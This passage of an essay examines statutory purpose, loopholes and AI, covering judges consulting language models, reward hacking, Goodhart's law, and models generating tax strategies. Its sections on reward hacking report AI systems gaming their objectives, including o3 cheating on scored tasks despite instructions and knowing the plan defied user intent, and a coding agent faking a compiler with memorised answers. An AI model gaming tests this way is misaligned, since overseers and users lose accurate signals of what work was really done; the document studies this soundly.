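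This argument is strongest against the idea that intent is what legislators had in mind, but even there it is not conclusive. People often adopt a plan that somebody else worked out, as a client does when signing a contract drafted by a lawyer. Members who voted for the 1885 Act after reading the committee's report could be said to have adopted its explanation. The argument from silence does not apply to the aim of a reasonable legislature or the best justification of the law, because neither depends on what anyone was thinking. The point about compromise does apply to both. A reasonable legislature also makes deals, and one good justification for enforcing a statute as written is that its opponents agreed to those words and no others.

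Some apparent loopholes are therefore the result of legislative bargains. A family that hired a maid in Ireland before she sailed was bringing in cheap labour under contract, but Congress had expressly allowed it. Suppose a mill owner had hired thirty maids the same way, then offered them jobs at his looms a month after they landed. He might well have complied with the wording, because the contracts made before the voyage were for domestic service. But he would have been using the exception for a purpose that probably nobody had bargained over.

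An AI system instructed to respect the purpose of every law could get the first case wrong by refusing to help the family, and so enforcing a stricter law than Congress passed. An express exception is good evidence of a bargain, and a record of a failed amendment is better. A gap at the edge of a definition is much weaker evidence because it may be accidental. Legislatures sometimes settle the matter in advance, for example by enacting an anti-avoidance rule under which courts look to purpose. Otherwise, somebody has to judge from the statute's history, which is often sparse.

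### Asking a model what words mean

Textualism seems to avoid these difficulties, because a legislature enacts a single text even when its members have different intentions. It also seems well suited to machines. Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* argues that textualists ultimately value only predictability, so they should welcome an imagined state-run language model that applies every statute and gives citizens binding advance rulings on whether a planned action is legal. But such predictability would also help anyone looking for a loophole. A company could submit a thousand versions of a scheme without risk and carry out whichever one the model approved. The possibility that a human judge may look past the wording now helps deter such schemes.

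Judge Kevin Newsom made a far more modest proposal in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024). The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether an insurer should cover James Snell, who had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's yard. The parties argued about whether this was "landscaping". Newsom consulted several dictionaries and could not extract a single test from them. The work in the photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, but he distrusted that reaction because he couldn't explain it.

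One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." The answer covered changes to land for aesthetic or practical purposes, including paths and fences, which was close to how Newsom thought people use the word. ChatGPT also said that installing a trampoline in the ground could be landscaping, while Google's Bard was more equivocal. In a separate opinion, Newsom suggested that judges should consider using such models alongside dictionaries, mainly because the models are trained on an enormous range of everyday writing. He also thought that a judge who published every query and answer would be more open than one who picks a definition without explaining why.

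He acknowledged that models invent facts, that lawyers might try several and pick the answer that helps their case, and that the training data may leave out people who write little online. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", it described a sled but not the knitted cap that the word also means in the American South.

*Snell* also shows that a model can lack a document that decides the case. Snell lost because he had stated in his insurance application that he did not install recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy. ChatGPT had not received the application, so its answer about landscaping may have been good but was of little use for finding out what the insurer had agreed to cover.

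### Objections to the proposal

Pruss and Allen raise three objections to using models this way. One is that judges keep their discretion, because someone still has to decide how much context to put in the question. They point to *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which decided whether a 1964 ban on discrimination because of "sex" protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Gorsuch held that it does, since an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men is treating him differently from a woman. Justice Alito replied that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood the words that way. Both justices are textualists, and a model's answer could support either of them, depending on whether the question included the attitudes of 1964.

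Another objection is that ordinary meaning is not a fact that can be measured. Textualists define it as what the words convey to a reasonable reader, who is imaginary. Pruss and Allen argue that this standard is no more real than legislative intent, which textualists mock as a fiction. Supporters of the models have tried to ground the standard in surveys. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, for instance, asked GPT how many participants in a survey would have called various objects a "vehicle", and tried different prompts until the answers resembled the real results. Pruss and Allen reply that this reconstructs an outcome the researchers already had. Their criticism is fair if the experiment is treated as a discovery about meaning. Researchers could test the prompt on words that nobody had yet surveyed, and the criticism would have more force if the prompt failed.

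The last objection is that even a perfect poll of the public could not legitimately replace a judgment, because the law gives judges the duty to decide. This is convincing against a judge who lets a model settle the case, but Newsom expressly rejected doing that. Pruss and Allen themselves expect judges to use models as flawed evidence, and ask them to give a model no more authority than a dictionary.

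A simpler limitation is that a question about the ordinary meaning of a phrase covers only the letter of a law, not its purpose. Newsom's second experiment, in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), also from the Eleventh Circuit, is an example. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence if someone was "physically restrained" to facilitate the crime. Newsom asked three models what the phrase ordinarily means, and their answers consistently required some tangible force, such as a grip or a rope. The court's earlier decisions had applied the increase to robbers who used only a gun. Those decisions make some sense if the increase exists to punish robbers who stop their victims from getting away, since few people would try to leave with a gun pointed at them. Newsom accepted that precedent bound him, but The Lawyer Mag's *US 11th Circuit judge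 explores AI's role in interpreting multi-word legal terms* reports that he doubted it was right.

### Whether the answer survives a change of wording

A reading of a statute is of little value if it changes when someone rephrases the question. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* describes how Newsom, in *Deleon*, put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each and found slight differences in phrasing around a common core. The answer was therefore not a fluke of one run. But he repeated the question word for word, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewording it would have changed the answer.

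Pruss and Allen expect wording to matter a lot, because a model processes each word in light of all the others, and a small change at the start can affect everything that follows. They infer this from how the models work and did not test it. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman re-examine Newsom's queries in *Snell* and report that his approach was brittle, although it had looked careful. They blame the chat window, which shows one answer at a time and hides how much the answers vary. They recommend software that displays many answers side by side and keeps a record of them.

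Nielsen and colleagues also suspect that judges will turn to models mostly in hard cases, where the models may be least reliable. They cite a study of a Chinese court in which judges decided first and then asked a model to justify the decision. Because models are sensitive to wording, a judge who works that way can rephrase the question until she gets the answer she wants.

The same variation appears when the wording of a law and its purpose support different readings. ChatGPT and Claude disagreed in this way about the Third Amendment, but a single question to each model doesn't show how stable either reading was.

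Researchers could run a better experiment based on the *Holy Trinity* case. They would write an imaginary statute, so that the models could not have memorized the outcome, and make its words broader than its apparent aim. People and models would then read it in several versions. One version would contain the text alone. Another would add a committee report explaining the narrow aim, and another would add a record showing that the bill's supporters had refused to vote for it without the broad wording. A reader who follows only the text should give the same answer every time. A good purposive reader should narrow the statute after seeing the report, but not after learning of the bargain. Researchers could also ask whether the contract is lawful, whether the church broke the law and whether it must pay, to test whether the answers depend on the evidence or on the phrasing.

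### Spotting an argument about purpose

Researchers have measured the more limited skill of identifying types of legal argument. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, used 272 decisions from the Czech Supreme Court and Supreme Administrative Court. Legal scholars often accuse Czech courts of formalism. Trained law students labeled eight types of argument in the decisions, including arguments from a statute's wording and from its purpose. At least two people read each decision, and the project took more than a thousand hours.

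The courts argued from purpose in 315 paragraphs and from wording in only 108, which is surprising for supposedly formalist judges. These counts are weaker evidence against the stereotype than they seem, because a judge who applies plain words without comment makes no argument about wording to count, and the labellers often disagreed about which arguments were based on wording. When the labellers judged whole decisions, they classified 64 per cent of the Supreme Court's as formalistic, and half of the Supreme Administrative Court's.

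Koref and colleagues then trained language models to find the arguments automatically. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of real arguments that it finds. The best model overall scored 55 out of 100 for arguments from purpose. A model would get about that score if it found 55 of every 100 such paragraphs and 55 per cent of its labels were correct. Random guessing scored 6. The models were small by current standards, partly because the researchers want to run them on 300,000 decisions, so a larger one might do better. But the task is also difficult for people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the students' agreement on arguments from purpose was 0.63 and 0.65 in the two parts of the project, slightly below the level that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions.

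The models did better at classifying whole decisions as formalistic or not. A system that first found the arguments and then classified each decision by their distribution scored about 84, averaged over the two classes. This makes it a promising tool for studying how courts justify their rulings across a country or over several decades.

Finding an argument about purpose is much easier than making a good one, because the court has already decided what the statute is for and written it down, often in a phrase that is easy to recognize. The labels also record an argument's type, not its quality. Earl wrote in *Riggs* that the purpose of the law of wills was to carry out people's final wishes. Gray could have replied that its purpose was to make inheritance certain. A perfect detector would label both as arguments from purpose, but the labels would give no reason to prefer either.

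The training data make this limitation worse, because the students labelled only the reasoning a court finally adopted and left out arguments it had explicitly rejected. A model trained on those labels never learns to recognise a failed argument about purpose. To argue well about a statute's purpose, it would have to choose among the possible purposes, find evidence for one, and recognise where the legislature deliberately chose not to pursue that purpose further.

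## Why pursuing a measurable target can defeat the aim behind it

An AI system may have all the information it needs about a statute's purpose and still defeat that purpose, because designers reward what they can measure and a law's purpose is often hard to measure. For example, a city that wants safe housing might count its inspectors' visits as a proxy, because it can't easily tell how thorough each inspection was. Reward hacking means scoring well on such a proxy without achieving what its author wanted.

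### The boat that did not finish the race

In the video game CoastRunners, boats race round a course, but players earn points for hitting targets. OpenAI trained a program to play it by reinforcement learning, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the program instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

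The program learned successfully. Points are a reasonable measure of racing when people are trying to win, but they stopped being one when the program pursued only points.

A proxy can also change behaviour outside the setting it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins so often in its metaphors. The company had rewarded a playful style for an optional "Nerdy" personality, and in 76 per cent of the datasets it checked, that reward favoured answers containing creature words. The personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. But during training, the habit grew almost as fast in answers written without the personality, where the reward did not apply.

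### Partial descriptions of an aim

A statute, like a game score, has the weakness of substituting a partial description for the aim behind it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* develops this parallel with three terms from AI safety research. The ideal specification is what the lawmaker or designer wants, the design specification is what they write down, and the revealed specification is what best describes the result. The article uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails, so that the rule's effects depart from its purpose.

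| | The boat race | Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | Win the race | Regulate fully driverless cars |
| Design specification | Collect points | Regulate cars that use AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive themselves without active human control |
| Revealed specification | Circle the lagoon | Ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance fall under the law too |

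Nevada's legislature had to replace its law to avoid effectively banning most new models.

Contracts have this weakness too. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for 200 dollars. This seemingly complete promise doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or rotten peas. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, careful drafting takes time and money, and a court can't verify some things that matter, such as how hard somebody tried. Designers of AI systems face much the same obstacles, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a flawed objective is normal and largely unavoidable.

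They also borrow a result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may then work better, even though the scores do provide real information about teaching.

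### Housing inspectors with 100 hours

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that maximizes a fixed target covering only some of the features of the world that people value. It assumes that people always prefer more of each feature, and that the features draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The paper proves that if the process settles down, every feature missing from the target ends at its lowest possible level. If any of a missing feature were left, the machine could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to score higher on the target.

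Suppose a team of housing inspectors has 100 hours a week. It spends *x* hours making more visits and *y* hours being thorough, for example by testing the wiring. The true value of its work is √*x* + √*y*, so the first few hours of each activity do the most good, but the city rewards only *x*.

| Hours on visits (*x*) | Hours on thoroughness (*y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
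| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The reward helps at first because the team was making too few visits. At the start, an extra hour of visits is worth three times as much as the hour of thoroughness it replaces. At 50 hours the two are worth the same, and every hour moved after that does harm. The last hour accounts for almost a quarter of the loss from the peak. But the city's own figures keep improving from 10 to 100, so the city could not tell from them that the policy had stopped working.

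Modest pressure on a proxy can therefore help even when heavy pressure does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small movements from the starting point are improvements if the target rewards whatever is most worth increasing at the moment and the machine wastes no resources. So early success is poor evidence that a target is safe to pursue indefinitely. The example is also consistent with the advice about teachers, since a team with no bonus would stay at 12.6, which is worse than 14.1 but better than 10.

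Under the theorem, the loss is unlimited only if pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and if the missing feature can fall low enough. Inspectors can't spend fewer than zero hours on thoroughness, so the value of their work stops falling at 10. A legal minimum would stop the fall sooner. If the city required 20 hours of thoroughness, the team would end at 80 and 20, worth 13.4, which is better than where it began. But the city would have to know which feature to protect, and "hours of thoroughness" is itself a proxy, since an inspector could meet the requirement by standing in a kitchen without checking anything.

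Of these assumptions, relentless pursuit is the one human inspectors are least likely to meet. Most would stop well short of 100 hours because they take some pride in the job or would be embarrassed by a fire in a flat they had passed, but a scheduling program has neither reason to stop.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more drastic conclusion about targets that reward outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues such a fixed target causes a catastrophe, a system acting at random is harmless, and a system with the right limit on its abilities is useful. To prevent the catastrophe, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. They acknowledge that most known reward hacking is benign. Their result concerns extremely capable systems and doesn't show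 how close any existing system is to causing a catastrophe.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had identified behind the law. All four could mislead the city even if making more visits did not leave less time to be thorough.

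| Mechanism | How it could affect the inspectors |
|---|---|
| Regressional: the proxy matches the aim only roughly | The city promotes whoever makes the most visits, who may simply have flats that are close together |
| Extremal: the match fails at unusual values | More visits led to more repairs when inspectors made 10 to 30 a week, but at 100 a week they are in too much of a hurry to find faults |
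| Causal: the proxy does not produce the aim | Visits and repairs both rose in wet months because tenants complained more, so extra visits in dry months achieve little |
| Adversarial: somebody exploits the measure | Inspectors record a knock on the door as a visit |

The harm done by the imperfect match depends on how large the rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the harm is very small. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme achievements, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. For example, if most visit counts are wrong by two or three but a software fault occasionally adds a thousand, a city that rewards the highest count will be rewarding software faults.

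### The same curve in trained models

Real training runs also show a rise followed by a fall. To train a language model on open-ended questions, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another model judge how many criteria each answer meets. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a small model this way on medical questions. A cheap judge supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost twenty times as much also graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

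Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but if it were only stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout rather than falling while the weaker judge's rose.

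This result could occur because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria omit something important. To separate these causes, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took criteria that the training judge had just begun to count as met and checked how often three stronger models all disagreed. With a weak training judge on medical questions, that share rose from 39 to 65 per cent. With a better judge it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, so better judging prevented much of the misapplication.

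It did not solve the second problem. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they graded without it. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the criteria rewarded answers for including a particular piece of content. This is close to what the theorem predicts. Similarly, a city that hired auditors to check every recorded visit would get accurate counts, but the wiring would still go untested.

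More capable systems sometimes do better. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, but not a second set that combined the features as a real user would. Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test but did considerably worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though it never vanished, and it grew with the size of the program. Some of the gap was clearly due to cheating. One agent, asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code), produced 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers. But an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the parts work together would also show a gap, so the weaker models' larger gaps may partly reflect a lack of skill.

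However, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, although one company's models were an exception in each. Greater capability can probably both reduce and increase cheating, because it makes the intended result easier to achieve but also makes more shortcuts available when that result is too hard.

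### Where laws differ from objectives

An objective sets what a system pursues, whereas most statutes limit what people may do while pursuing their own aims. A housing code, for example, does not require landlords to maximise anything. The theorem therefore applies more directly to an official with a performance target than to a landlord. It can still apply to the landlord, because a landlord seeking profit has a reason to spend less on whatever the code leaves out. If the code requires heating and smoke alarms but not soundproofing, tenants may end up with poorly soundproofed homes.

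Courts can repair some gaps between a law's wording and its purpose. Judges eventually narrowed the American computer-fraud statute, though they refused to broaden the one on home recording. An AI system's training has no equivalent check, because the scoring procedure applies the same formula to every attempt, however absurd the result. Once a company deploys the system, courts can rule on what it does, but only in disputes that somebody brings. A program that makes ten thousand decisions a day, each costing a tenant three dollars, may never give anyone enough reason to sue.

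Legislatures can also amend a law, whereas the theorem assumed that nobody changes the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes to the target can restore steady improvement, as long as the machine does not change the world faster than people can react. Suppose the city reviews its bonus once a year. If the inspectors move ten hours a year towards visits, they need four years to reach the best balance, and the city has several chances to notice the shift. A scheduling program could go from 10 hours of visits to 100 in its first week, long before the first review.

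Lawmakers are often slow to act even when they know about the problem. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by the number of operations a machine could perform per second. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts how the government raised the threshold six times between 1994 and 2000, from 195 million operations to 85 billion. By the late 1990s, buyers could link ordinary computers together and outperform most supercomputers, but controls based on that measure lasted until 2006. Raising the threshold was much easier than replacing the measure. In October 2022, the government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to comply, and the government closed the gap a year later. AI could help companies redesign products faster without doing much to speed up the government's response.

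Frequent changes help somewhat. When Yang and colleagues scored their model on a new random selection of about half the criteria at each step, its later decline on science questions was about 16 points instead of about 22. A state can't enforce a random half of its statutes, although its officials can vary what they inspect. It also can't keep its laws secret the way a software developer can keep tests secret. This matters because a model may cheat more when it can see how it is scored. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated over 43 times more often on one set of tasks than on another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring program in the first set, though those tasks may also have been harder.

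People also rely on shared norms when they follow a rule. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. Her contract does not mention vases, but when there is one in her path she walks round it, because she knows that a court or an employer would hold her responsible for breaking it and that she would feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes would knock the vase over.

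In 2018 the robot seemed to fail because it did not know about the norm. Language models now know a great deal about norms, but this has not stopped them from cheating. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on a programming task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of 20 runs. When asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended, it planned to cheat in 95 per cent, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Human testers had money at stake on the same kinds of task, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. A few used simpler tricks, such as starting the clock late. Rogero reports that in June 2026 METR found that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated on one set of software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested.

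Finally, a penalty differs from a price because it marks an act as wrong. A parking fee and a parking fine may both be 50 dollars, but someone who pays the fee has done nothing wrong. Suppose the fine for driving through the park is 50 dollars and wardens catch one van in ten, so that each trip costs five dollars in fines on average. If the short cut saves eight dollars, routing software that treats the fine as an expense will use it every time. Some companies already treat parking tickets this way, but most drivers have reasons to obey the ban beyond the fine, such as guilt and reputation. These enter the software's calculation only if a designer includes them. The designer could instead remove the park from the map, which would make the software obey the ban's wording, but the park would still not be quiet if the software then sent drones over the lawn.

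### Misreading, breaking and gaming a rule

Suppose the city pays inspectors for each visit and defines a visit as entering a home and completing a checklist. The city can correct an inspector who misreads this rule to include phone calls, and it can dismiss one who invents visits. But a third inspector enters forty homes a day and truthfully ticks every box after a glance from the hallway. She has followed the rule, so the city can't correct her for misreading it or dismiss her for breaking it.

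The same behaviour can fall into different categories depending on the instructions. o3 was using a gap in its instructions when it exploited a test flaw that nobody had mentioned, but it was disobeying them when it did so after METR had told it not to cheat. Its answers about the user's intention make it unlikely that it misread the instructions in either case.

As METR points out, the boat's program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not have known that it was defeating anyone's purpose. A law that punishes only deliberate abuse would therefore not cover such a program. It might not cover the designer either, because the designer chose the score as the target in good faith.

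## What counts as a loophole and what AI finds when asked to look

A loophole is a course of action that complies with a rule as written but defeats its purpose. The inspector who truthfully ticked every box after a glance from the hallway was using one. In *New Book*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly defines a "hack" as something a system permits but its designers neither anticipated nor wanted. A loophole can be anticipated, though, because lawmakers can know about a gap for years without closing it. It does have to comply with the rule, and courts have the final say on that, so a reading that judges would reject does not open a loophole.

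### One tax bill in six categories

Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which means arranging one's affairs so that no duty to pay arises, from evasion, which means breaching that duty and hiding the breach. Using a loophole is a form of avoidance, but so is ordinary planning that legislatures encourage, such as saving in a pension to get the tax relief.

A single fact can move a payment from one category to another. An American tax law of 2017 capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018 onwards. With a cap of $10,000, for example, a homeowner who owed $15,000 a year could no longer deduct $5,000 of it. Some homeowners therefore tried to pay their 2018 tax before the end of 2017. As Schneier recounts in his essay *Hacking the Tax Code*, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruled just before the new year that this was mostly not legal. Its legality depended on whether the local authority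 had already assessed the 2018 tax.

| What happens | Category |
|---|---|
| She may pay her 2017 bill in December or January, and chooses December | Ordinary planning |
| The town has already assessed her 2018 tax, and she pays it in December 2017 to deduct all of it | Loophole, if Congress wanted the cap to cover 2018's taxes |
| She does the same, but Congress had added a clause allowing it | Intended exception |
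| The town has not assessed the tax, and she sends an estimate and openly claims the deduction | Failed avoidance |
| The town has not assessed the tax, and she forges a bill | Evasion |
| A typing error in the statute starts the cap in 2028, and she pays as usual | Drafting error |

Whether early payment of an assessed bill is a loophole depends on what Congress wanted. If the cap was supposed to raise more money from 2018's property taxes, early payment defeats that purpose. If Congress only wanted a new rule to start on a certain date, the taxpayer has used the old rule while it still applied.

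The 2017 law also contained an intended exception and a drafting error. Schneier mentions a special tax break for oil and gas partnerships, which may be bad policy, but a partnership that claims it is doing what Congress allowed. The drafting error left the families of dead soldiers with surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Such an error is a loophole only if somebody can use it to escape what the law was meant to require. Schneier calls this one a bug but not a vulnerability, since nobody could exploit it.

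Published figures often mix these categories. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) puts the cost of tax-minimisation schemes to the US government at more than $600 billion a year, but it cites an IRS estimate of the "tax gap", the tax that people legally owed and did not pay. That estimate includes evasion, mistakes and failed avoidance, but excludes loopholes that worked.

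### What it costs to use a loophole

Most people never use a complex loophole, largely because it would cost more than it saved. They would have to pay for advice, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues report that many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. Their experts needed at least nine hours to work out and verify each known strategy, even though public sources had already outlined it. There are also transaction costs, such as setting up a trust or paying another party to take part. Finally, taxpayers risk the tax authority challenging the scheme and demanding the tax plus a penalty.

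If a scheme saves *S* in tax, advice costs *A*, transactions cost *T*, the authority defeats the scheme with probability *q*, and the penalty is a fraction *f* of the tax, the expected gain is

$$G = S - A - T - q(1+f)S$$

Suppose advice costs $9,000, transactions cost $3,000, the authority defeats one scheme in ten, and the penalty is 20 per cent. The scheme is then worthwhile only if it would save someone more than about $13,600. If software cuts the cost of advice to $100, the threshold falls to about $3,500, and many more people have a reason to try it.

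Thousands of tax lawyers and accountants already search the tax code for loopholes. In his essay, Schneier asks what would happen if someone gave a machine-learning system the whole code, or every country's code, and told it to minimise tax. It might find dozens of new loopholes, or millions. He doubts that governments could keep up, because passing any tax law is slow and contentious, and a loophole that nobody closes gradually becomes normal practice. When he wrote the essay, he considered such a search "still science fiction".

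Cheap advice would not remove the other costs, and heavy use could increase one of them. If so many people adopt the scheme that the authority notices and defeats it in half of cases, the threshold rises to $7,750 even if advice costs $100. A scheme may therefore last longer if a few companies use it discreetly than if a chatbot recommends it to everybody.

The formula also shows why a bad legal argument can be worth money. If a scheme would certainly lose in court but the authority examines only one return in ten, *q* is only 10 per cent. AI could therefore cost governments a lot of revenue even if it finds no real loopholes.

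### Gaps found with logic

Yale law professor Scott Shapiro expects machines to find loopholes before lawyers do, because machines take rules more seriously than the people who wrote them. In *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026), he traces the idea to a class he taught with computer scientist Ruzica Piskac on tools that use mathematical logic to verify software. One such tool, a model checker, explores the states that a program can reach and reports any path to a forbidden one. Microsoft used a model checker to catch faults in the small programs that connect Windows to printers and graphics cards.

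To apply such tools to law, someone first has to translate the rules into formulas. A program called a solver then looks for a set of facts that satisfies all the formulas. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system that does this for financial regulation. It combines the law and the facts of a company's case with the assumption that no penalty is due. If the solver finds a contradiction, the company broke the law.

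A search for loopholes works backwards from an unwanted result to a situation that produces it without breaking the rules. In the park example, a programmer would enter the ban on vehicles and the fact that a loudspeaker is not a vehicle, list noise as the unwanted result, and ask for a situation in which the park is noisy but nobody has broken the ban. The solver would return the man with the loudspeaker. It can find gaps between the rules and a purpose only if a person has already written that purpose down.

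Translating a statute into formulas can also introduce gaps. In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, if the solver finds no contradiction in a case that should be a violation, the system treats the formulas as wrong and rewrites them until a contradiction appears. That is reasonable when the regulator has already established the violation. In a search for unknown loopholes, though, the solver's result doesn't show whether the gap is in the statute or in the formulas, so a lawyer has to check.

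Shapiro recommends formal logic for rules that resemble code, such as those on employee benefits, according to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, course notes on an interview with him. He would not use it for negligence or due process, where it could give a false appearance of precision. He also thinks that any tool that helps people comply with rules will help others search for loopholes. His example is J.Crew, which used the wording of its loan documents to disadvantage its creditors without breaching it.

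Courts can close many of the gaps a solver would report. American judges may disregard a transaction that has no real economic effect apart from saving tax, and may treat a series of artificial steps as one. Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* argues that literal readings by AI are incompatible with these doctrines, which depend on purpose and economic reality. "Incompatible" is probably too strong, since a language model can be told about the doctrines and asked to apply them. But the doctrines are hard to write as formulas, so a solver given only the detailed rules would produce many schemes that a judge would reject.

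### A known scheme rediscovered

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, ran a search of this type for an imaginary multinational that owned a patent. They translated selected tax and company rules from the United States, Europe and Bermuda into code. Their program could set up subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer it. It explored many sequences of these actions, favoring those that left more profit after tax.

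To spot loopholes without defining each law's purpose, the researchers compared only plans that earned revenue in all four main countries, a total of $1.13 billion. These plans were economically equivalent, so they should have left roughly equal profits if the law treated them alike. Instead, they fell into groups separated by sharp drops in profit. The researchers then checked which provisions the most profitable group relied on, and two Dutch provisions on dealings with low-tax jurisdictions stood out.

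Those provisions were part of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The scheme lasted so long that its legal basis must have been fairly sound, so this search did find a real loophole. But the researchers had chosen the scheme as their test case and encoded about a dozen laws with it in mind. Finding it among hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law would be far harder. The program does not check whether a deduction is valid. The researchers treat tax calculations as a range of arguments that lawyers would find more or less convincing.

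### Tax strategies written by language models

Language models can work directly from statutes, so nobody has to encode the law first. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested several models on 36 known strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's public registry of transactions it challenges. Most of the strategies exploited the wording of the law to escape tax altogether. The others delayed the tax or shifted income to someone who pays less tax.

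The researchers asked whether each strategy was "viable" and whether it was "correct". A viable strategy has a reasonable basis in the law, which may protect a taxpayer from penalties if they disclose the strategy. A correct one would also succeed in court. Many strategies are viable but not correct, and taxpayers who use them hope that nobody will test them.

The models called strategies viable too readily. For each strategy, the researchers replaced one step with another that made the strategy certain to fail. Of the 36 sabotaged strategies, OpenAI's o3 still considered 12 viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro considered 14 viable, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 considered 20 viable. None of the three models considered any of them correct, which was a stricter standard, but this is weak evidence of good judgment because the researchers had kept revising the sabotaged strategies until all three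 models rejected every one by that standard.

Two older models also had to devise complete strategies. For each known strategy, they received the background facts, the goals and the relevant extracts of law, but none of the steps. Human experts judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully worked. One of o1-preview's successful strategies seems to be new. It used rules about accounting periods to get round a restriction on deducting losses.

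The experts' top grade meant that a strategy worked under the extracts supplied, but a court would also consider the rest of the law. The same researchers wrote in *Tax Notes* (excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, 2026) that the new strategy is "probably a loser in court". It is therefore probably not a loophole. They also think taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS, which would make it hard to use unnoticed. They still call it a "wake-up call", which seems fair because o1-preview produced a plausible new scheme from ordinary legal texts.

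### Flaws planted in statutes

Some flaws in the law can do damage without helping anyone avoid a duty. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) borrow a term from computer security, where a zero-day is a flaw that the software's developer does not yet know about. They define a legal zero-day as a new discovery about how laws work that comes from outside the legal system, takes effect without litigation or an official's decision, causes serious disruption, and takes weeks or months to repair.

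Their main example is Australia's constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, several members were found to hold a second citizenship, some without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the government's majority was at risk. This was not a loophole, because nobody had complied with the rule while defeating its purpose. The example also fits the third criterion imperfectly, because the High Court had to rule on who was disqualified.

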